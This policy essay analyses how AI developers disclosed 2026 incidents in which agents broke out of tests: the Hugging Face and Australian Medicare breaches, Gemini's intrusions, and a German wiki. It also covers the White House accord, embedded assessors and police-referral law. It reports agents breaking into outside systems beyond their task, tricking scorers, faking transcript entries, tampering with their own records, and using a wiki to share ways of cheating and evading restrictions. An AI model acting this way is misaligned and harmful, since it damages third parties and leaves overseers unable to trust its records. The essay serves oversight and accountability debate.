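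They also checked whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant by picking 100 random messages from the board and searching their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This sort of test is very useful to investigators who depend on a company for data.

The investigation also improved on OpenAI's July account, which had described models trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly seeking information about the scorer so that they could fool it, and that at least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records.

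However, OpenAI and the investigators had agreed in advance on seven questions and a period of 18 days, from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The agreement left out:

- the agents' activity in May
- the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were any good
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to fix
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern

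OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators could describe the terms of their visit and say whether a redaction had removed something important to their conclusions. They flagged one redaction, which covered how the main model was trained and used.

These terms make sense for studying how the agents behaved, as the investigators set out to do, but they are poor terms for judging OpenAI's conduct. The investigators had agreed not to ask the obvious questions about disclosure: who at OpenAI knew about the earlier break-outs, when they knew, and why they let the tests go on. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures". The public is still relying on OpenAI's version of the events of May and June.

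Any investigator, invited or not, would face two further problems. First, the agents under investigation had faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the team found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out better ones. Second, there was far too much material for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They found no sign that the model had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

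### The Medicare portal

After the hack, OpenAI searched billions of old training and test runs to see what else its agents had done. By August 12, its security team had written up a break-in at an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released to parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not get non-public data from one official website, it broke into the Medicare portal instead. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs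 the portal, noticed at the time.

OpenAI emailed its notice on September 10, four weeks after its staff documented the breach, to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia staff saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, Australian time, and complained about the delay, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

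OpenAI said it had spent the month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first can be justified, because a wrong notice wastes the victim's time and can cause needless alarm, but this notice still seems to have been inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its September 28 statement, reproduced by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A security team would want to know about stolen credentials immediately, because they keep working until somebody changes them.

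OpenAI apologised in its September statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, Fischer and Presta note. On October 6 OpenAI's Jason Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately in future and to extend its review back to November 2025. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

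The apology also covered incidents at three other Australian bodies. A model obtained system settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau through a public mapping tool. Agents found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and used it to retrieve survey statistics. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the data they downloaded seems to have been public anyway. A reporting threshold based on harm would exclude all three incidents, and perhaps the Medicare breach too, since OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Yet the four cases together are more informative than any one of them, because they show agents repeatedly probing government systems to answer ordinary research questions.

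The Australian government was also slow to disclose the breach. It told the public two weeks after receiving OpenAI's email, and the released messages show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. There can be good reasons to wait, such as fixing the vulnerability before publicising it. The company is not always at fault for the gap between telling a victim and telling the public.

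### Gemini and the three companies

Google's incidents happened in May, during a hacking test of its Gemini model by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Irregular had told Gemini to get information from a made-up company that shared its name with a real one, and had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's network. In two others, it found exposed login details and used them to enter the systems of two more companies, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

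Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, after news of the Hugging Face hack. Google confirmed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked, nearly two months later by Fischer and Presta's count. Google did inform the three victims and the federal authorities, but the dates are not public.

Unlike most companies, Google has explained why it did not disclose its model's intrusions into other companies' systems. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not regard the intrusions as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), because they had caused no harm and Gemini had stopped each time once it recognised that it was in a real company's systems. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay researchers to find flaws in their systems.

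The bug bounty comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties agree to be tested, and nothing suggests that these companies had agreed to let Gemini in. The argument that no harm was done is better, but it would exclude nearly every near miss from disclosure. Outsiders have only Google's word that Gemini stopped on its own, but if it did, other developers would benefit from knowing how and why.

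Engadget also reports that Irregular tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and links misconfigured test environments to break-outs at those companies too. Misconfiguration can't explain every break-out at OpenAI, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped OpenAI's own sandbox through a software flaw. But when several developers share a contractor, an early report from one could prevent the same mistake at the others.

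### The German wiki

OpenAI had decided not to disclose that its agents took over a German wiki, but Reuters and a group of outside researchers revealed the takeover on September 4. The researchers found the activity in late August by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents, according to Reuters' story, which NDTV carries in full as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.

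The agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used its pages as a message board to share ways of cheating on tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup copies.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Server logs also showed that OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, and said the wiki did not belong in that report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

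The wiki did fall outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI had set that scope itself and could have published a separate notice. On July 28 it had told the public that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face hack, and that its models had used exposed login details for "a few accounts" in other tests. That statement may have been a full account of what OpenAI knew or a rather selective one, depending on when it learned about the wiki.

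Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered the agents' attempts to tamper with the site an attempted hack, but OpenAI disputed this. The disagreement is relevant to reporting because OpenAI later justified its silence by saying that the episode was not a security incident.

### Cases the companies disclosed themselves

Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that the company did not name them. Fischer and Presta describe Anthropic's published report on its models' break-outs as comprehensive. Meta has also disclosed that its models got into outside organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that the public learned of the Anthropic and Meta cases after OpenAI's July announcement. Both companies may have looked for such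 incidents because of the Hugging Face hack, or they may have already known about them and found it easier to disclose them after OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed a separate case on July 20, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face hack. Another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI had paused the model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

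### Who knew what, and when

The table sets out the timing of each case in 2026. "Unknown" means that the date is not in the public accounts discussed above.

| Incident | When it happened | Company knew | Victim told | Public told | First to disclose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | Found it itself; OpenAI's role, July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role, July 21 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI |
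| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | Australian government | Information Age; Cyprus Mail |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Weeks before September 4 | Unknown | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters | NDTV |
| RubyGems, a software package service (OpenAI) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI | Engadget |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | Unknown | Nearly two months after Google knew | Wall Street Journal | Gulf News; Fischer and Presta |
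| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between late July and early September | Anthropic | The Straits Times; Mission Local |
| Outside organisations (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between late July and early September | Meta | Mission Local |
| Sandbox escape and GitHub post (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July 20 | OpenAI | KQED |

In the four cases with the fullest dates, someone other than the developer told the public first. This doesn't show that companies usually wait to be found out, because incidents that outsiders uncover attract reporters and parliamentary inquiries, which establish dates, whereas a company that discloses an incident itself can leave out when it learned of it. The Australian case is also unusual because OpenAI had told the victim, who chose when to go public.

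Slow detection caused much of the delay. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach and four more to tell Services Australia. The government then took another two weeks to tell the public. Google did not hear about Gemini's intrusions for roughly two months. Legal deadlines usually run from discovery, as California's does, although state officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold for a report. Such a deadline would have shortened the four weeks OpenAI took to tell Services Australia, but not the eight weeks it took to discover the breach., Shortening detection times would take a requirement that companies monitor their agents properly.

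Victims can't be relied on to detect breaches either. Hugging Face, a technology company that was using AI to monitor its own systems, caught the intruders within days, but Services Australia learned about its breach from OpenAI almost three months later.

The table can't show which company's models are the most dangerous. OpenAI has the most entries, but it also searched billions of old runs, and a company that looks harder will find more. OpenAI may also run more agents or have had worse controls. The table includes only incidents that someone disclosed, so it can't show how many are missing.

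In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers did not mean they had had none. Meta disclosed incidents soon afterwards, and Gemini had broken into three companies two months before the article, though Google may well not have known yet. Developers absent from the table may have had no incidents, never checked for any, or found some and chosen not to disclose them.

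## Can pledges and invited assessors make company-set standards trustworthy?

Since the Hugging Face hack, the largest American developers have offered the public two new reasons to trust them. Six companies signed a safety pledge at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside researchers work inside their offices. Companies still set their own reporting thresholds, so whether the public can trust these standards depends largely on how well companies are likely to set them.

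### The case for voluntary standards

An AI company has the evidence of what its models did and the means to search it. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed on July 30 by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. After a fourth turned up in August, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found nothing else as serious. A regulator would struggle to run such a search, and no American law clearly required Anthropic to search or to publish the results.

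Companies can also act quickly. In September OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because it did not meet the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). No official had to prove anything first. About a week after apologising to Australia for the Medicare breach, OpenAI promised to notify future victims immediately. A legislature would need months at best to make that change. OpenAI's police referrals also rose at least 27-fold in about a year without a new law.

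Replacing voluntary standards with legal ones could also lead companies to disclose less. Once a law defines a reportable incident, a company's lawyers may advise it to report only incidents that meet the definition. Anthropic might then have kept its four incidents private.

### Who pays for a mistake

This shows that companies can report well, but whether they will do so when it hurts them depends on their incentives.

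Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a case is dangerous. If the company reports it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f, where C_f is the cost of a false alarm. If the company stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_m, where C_m is the cost of a missed case. Reporting is the cheaper choice when:

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed case causes a loss of 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. But if the company bears the whole loss from a false alarm and only a tenth of the loss from a missed case, because most of the harm falls on strangers, then a missed case loses it 9.9 units and its threshold rises to 1/10.9, or about 9%.

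This can do damage even if everyone is honest. If a company has 100 cases that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, reporting them all would cause about 95 false alarms, a loss of 95 units. Reporting none would miss about five dangerous cases, a loss to society of 495 units. But the company itself would lose only 49.5 units by staying silent, so it would report none of them.

The numbers are invented, and the direction of the bias depends on the kind of report. With user referrals, the company doesn't bear the full harm of a false alarm either, because the police visit the user. A company that bore a tenth of the harm from both false alarms and missed cases would return to the 1% threshold, and fear of lawsuits could lower it further. So the argument does not prove that companies refer too few users.

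It is more worrying for model incidents, where most of the harm from reporting falls on the developer, while the harm from silence falls largely on whoever the model hacked or might hack next. The simple rule also assumes that a correct report does no harm, but correctly reporting a model incident can bring press coverage and investigations. If that harms the company by 5 units, its threshold for reporting rises from 9% to about 17%. If the harm is 9.9 units or more, the company never gains by reporting, even when it is certain that the danger was real.

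This version fits the record of 2026 better than one about uncertainty. Google knew what Gemini had done when the company decided not to tell the public. Google gave a different reason for that decision, so this doesn't establish its motive, but more certainty would not have changed the decision.

### Lawsuits, reputation and staff

Several pressures discourage companies from staying silent, and the most obvious is the threat of lawsuits. If OpenAI expected to pay the full cost of every case it missed, its threshold for reporting would match society's. But a company pays only for the missed cases that come to light. If one in ten does, and the company pays in full for that one, it bears a tenth of the total cost. A mass shooting will nearly always come to light, along with the attacker's chat history, whereas a near miss recorded on a company's own servers may never be discovered.

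Governments are adding to the legal pressure. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes investigations of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Cases like these probably encourage disclosure when a company expects to be found out anyway. Otherwise they probably discourage it, because a frank incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it.

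Reputation has a similar weakness. Coming forward early, as Anthropic and Meta did, surely looks better than being caught, but the public can't punish a company for staying silent if it never finds out.

Employees do know, so they are the most interesting check. The public learned of OpenAI's debate over the Tumbler Ridge attacker because some employees talked to reporters. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned this autumn because he thought AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

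Speaking up carries risks. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face hack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI may have had good grounds, but their remaining colleagues will probably hesitate more to tell outsiders anything awkward.

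### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length. Each company is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways"
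2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of its board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems are fixed

Under these commitments, a company reports problems to its own board. None of the four requires it to tell a victim, a government or the public about a model incident. Google's months of public silence about Gemini would not have breached the accord, although the intrusions might have.

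External auditors are the only outsiders who verify anything. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

The accord sets no penalty for a breach. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The main legal risk in breaking it may be an FTC case, as with a company's own policies.

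On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the six signatories added dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

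The dates help, because from January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But the auditors may arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and Stan notes that they have no deadline to finish.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Associated Press that the accord leaves room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacks. The accord itself says that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

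A law would also solve an antitrust problem that the companies can't solve by themselves. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may expose them to antitrust claims because they are competitors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared reporting threshold would be useful, but companies may be nervous about agreeing on one in private.

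### Promises that companies have weakened

The signatories have made promises before. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine leading AI companies on safety, found in its 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. KQED's July report on the finding included no response from any of the four companies.

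Nathan Calvin of Encode AI made a similar criticism of Anthropic. He objected that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering aggressively for biological risks. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic does give things up for safety, but it does not restore the commitment.

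A respectable argument for dropping such promises is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. Calvin's list of complaints includes an Anthropic comment to that effect, "you can't do safety from second place". Reporting an incident is far less of a burden than halting development, so a company that gives up on pausing might still report honestly. But the same company can rewrite its rules on both pausing and reporting, and competition gives it a reason to loosen either one.

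More recently, on September 12, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its evaluator programme nine weeks later. Transluce, one of the participating organisations, wrote that its own access was not comparable to employee-like access.

### What invited assessors are allowed to see

An invited assessor is an outside evaluator whom a company admits on terms it has agreed to. Those terms have varied widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Since then, the most ambitious arrangements have been at Anthropic and OpenAI.

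Anthropic's offer to METR, announced on October 15, is the more generous. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR can describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

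Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions. METR is the only organisation with this level of access so far. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

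OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication | Source |
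|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited redactions; no prior approval | CNA |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, periods and staff, for four months | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | UA.News; thezvi |
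| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Records and model versions from that one run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | thezvi; Boise State Public Radio |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Transluce |
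| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI and Goodfire have not defined | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | thezvi |

OpenAI can also ask for delays in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September included time to fix problems before publication, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for an unfixed security hole, but less so for a finding that OpenAI failed to tell somebody about a breach, because publishing that finding would not help an attacker.

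The rules about talking to staff are more troubling. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

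These limits matter for reporting. To learn why OpenAI's warnings in May never reached the right people, an assessor would start with the messages and then talk to the people who wrote them. Under these rules, a worried employee outside the approved group has no confidential way to approach Apollo's team.

OpenAI has replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Its assessors also have some useful protections. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affected its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's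 board.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what gets investigated. The article is right about independence but slightly unfair to the assessors, who can still learn a lot about the models. Unlike the other assessors, Goodfire does work that resembles a contractor's, and thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

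The bigger gap is that OpenAI has not asked any of the four to check whether it follows its own safety commitments, including its rules on when to report an incident. They will study how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors catch bad behaviour. METR had proposed analysing internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, but OpenAI's first phase is narrower. No announced assessment at either company covers user referrals, so assessors would still not see a decision not to report someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

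### What the assessors have found so far

The best evidence for inviting in outside assessors is an incident that Anthropic found while gathering files for METR. Anthropic's first scan for break-outs had missed a batch of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across the batch in August, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. Without METR's request, Anthropic might not have found it.

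METR's published reviews have been blunter than one might expect from an invited assessor. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But they found Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

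That last finding shows why outside review is useful, since a member of the public who read Anthropic's report carefully would have come away too reassured. The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it predated METR's new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but published reviews can't show how often companies use a veto, because a vetoed review would never appear.

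METR has also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found gaps in it.

A second review of Anthropic's report, in November, covered AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of this danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading the fuller study behind the review, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already (comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

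Readers can't settle the question for themselves. For this work Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. In its statement on the redactions, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

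Relying on METR is still better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But METR's disagreement has no formal consequences. Anthropic wrote the threshold and, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), has updated it since the previous report. If METR thinks a model has crossed the threshold, it can say so publicly, but Anthropic decides whether to agree and what, if anything, to do.

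## Should the law require AI companies to report more users to the police?

Neither Canada nor the United States requires AI companies to report users who seem to be planning violence. Canadian privacy law says a company "may" disclose personal information when it sees a risk of significant harm, as Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* points out. American law allows providers to disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury but doesn't require them to, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026).

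The European Union comes closer, because its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to promptly tell the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. But as of March 2026, the Act covered chatbots only when they were built into a very large platform or search engine, according to *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026).

### The case for a duty

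British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has pushed hardest for a legal duty to report. After meeting OpenAI in February, he said AI companies "cannot be trusted" to set their own reporting thresholds, Island Social Trends reported. He wants a single national threshold and "clear consequences" for companies that fail to report people planning violence, according to CJDC-TV. *B.C. premier calls for stronger AI chatbot reporting requirements* (Kaur, 2026) reports that Bill C-34 contains no such duty and that Eby's government has said it may consider a provincial law if gaps remain.

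Giansante makes a more general argument in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. The article is on the site of CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, but gives only Giansante's opinion. Banks must flag transactions that look like money laundering, and health professionals must report some dangerous patients, because failing to report can be catastrophic. Giansante argues that no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at stake, especially if it faces no consequences for failing to meet that standard.

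Giansante also thinks a company facing no consequences will tend not to act. This is less certain for referring users to the police, since OpenAI sharply increased its referrals without a law requiring it to.

The stronger part of the argument is that nobody outside the companies knows the rules for reporting users. In October 2026, *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al.) compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. None of the six companies disclosed which facts decide a referral. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent threats to people, but its privacy policy separately allows it to share data with governments to protect property. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm "to any person or to property", while Google and xAI don't say who might receive the information.

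American law doesn't require any of the six companies to report threats to the police, so these differences are the companies' own choices. A user who types the same threat into two chatbots may get a visit from the police over one and only a warning from the other. A legal threshold for reporting would end this inconsistency. Eby adds that it would protect the companies from privacy complaints, since they would be "just following the law", paNOW reported.

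### What the critics expect to go wrong

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, thinks AI companies know too little to predict violence. Professionals who assess threats look at a person's intent, capability and inclination, and draw on psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. A chatbot company mostly has what the person typed. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab predicts that a company with a legal duty to report would protect itself by reporting anything ambiguous, and that police, who already struggle with large volumes of digital evidence, would have to sort through the reports.

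Diab's best example is Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI did not know that police had gone to the attacker's home on several mental-health calls, that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, or that police had seized guns from the household and kept them until the lawful owner petitioned to get them back.

But those facts also support requiring more reports. OpenAI had the violent scenarios, the police knew about the guns and the hospital stays, and nobody had both. If a company lacks the context to judge a threat, that is a reason to let somebody with more context judge it. The main difficulty is volume, because the police would have to check every ambiguous report against what they already knew about the person.

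Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, is more worried about surveillance. A company that must report dangerous users has to watch all its users, and he expects the same duty to spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would like to see how the present system works before replacing it, so he would start by making companies publish the standards they use to escalate a case, along with yearly totals of what they disclose to the police. If those standards turned out to be too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones.

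Transparency would not have produced a referral in June 2025, but it would have let people debate OpenAI's referral threshold before anyone died. Some might have noticed that the threshold depended on a user explicitly describing a plan.

Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, is open to a legal duty to report but doubts that it would be easy to draft. She told The Canadian Press that the police should hear about a serious concern even if the threat is not imminent, but that sending them every possible suspicion is "just not workable". Canada considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after significant pushback. Laidlaw expects that a baseline set by law would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. If she is right, such a law might not have saved lives in Tumbler Ridge.

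### Half a million false flags

The earlier example of false alarms started with 10,000 accounts that had already worried somebody. A company that scans for threats checks every user, which makes the problem of false alarms much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning violence. An automated detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else.

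| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 499,999,500 |
| Flagged | 495 | About 500,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | About 499.5 million |

About one flag in a thousand is real.

Real detectors are probably worse than this. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a murder from somebody planning one, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users, it would produce five million false flags. Barez thinks patterns across several sessions are more revealing than single statements. Looking for those patterns would help, but the company would have to keep and analyse more of what people write.

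Human reviewers would remove most of the half a million names before the company referred anyone to the police. Suppose they recognise 90% of the real planners and dismiss 99% of the harmless users. The company would then refer about 445 planners and 5,000 harmless people, so one referral in twelve would identify a real planner. That rate is far better than it would be without review. It is perhaps tolerable if the police respond with a phone call or a quiet conversation, but it would be far too low to justify armed raids.

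The review is affordable. At ten minutes per flag, it would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 50 full-time staff. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem, because strangers would read the conversations of half a million people who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user data and work under confidentiality rules, but careful review requires them to read the private context around a flag.

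However, companies already review users' conversations voluntarily. A duty to report only cases a reviewer had already judged dangerous would not, by itself, expose more people's conversations to review. It would mainly change what reviewers do when they are unsure.

If the law fines a company for missing an attacker but not for a false alarm, reviewers will dismiss fewer doubtful cases. Suppose they now recognise 98% of the planners but dismiss only 95% of the harmless users. The company would refer about 40 more planners and 20,000 more harmless people, or 500 extra false alarms for each extra planner. Diab fears this kind of overreporting, which can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

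### What happens to the people referred

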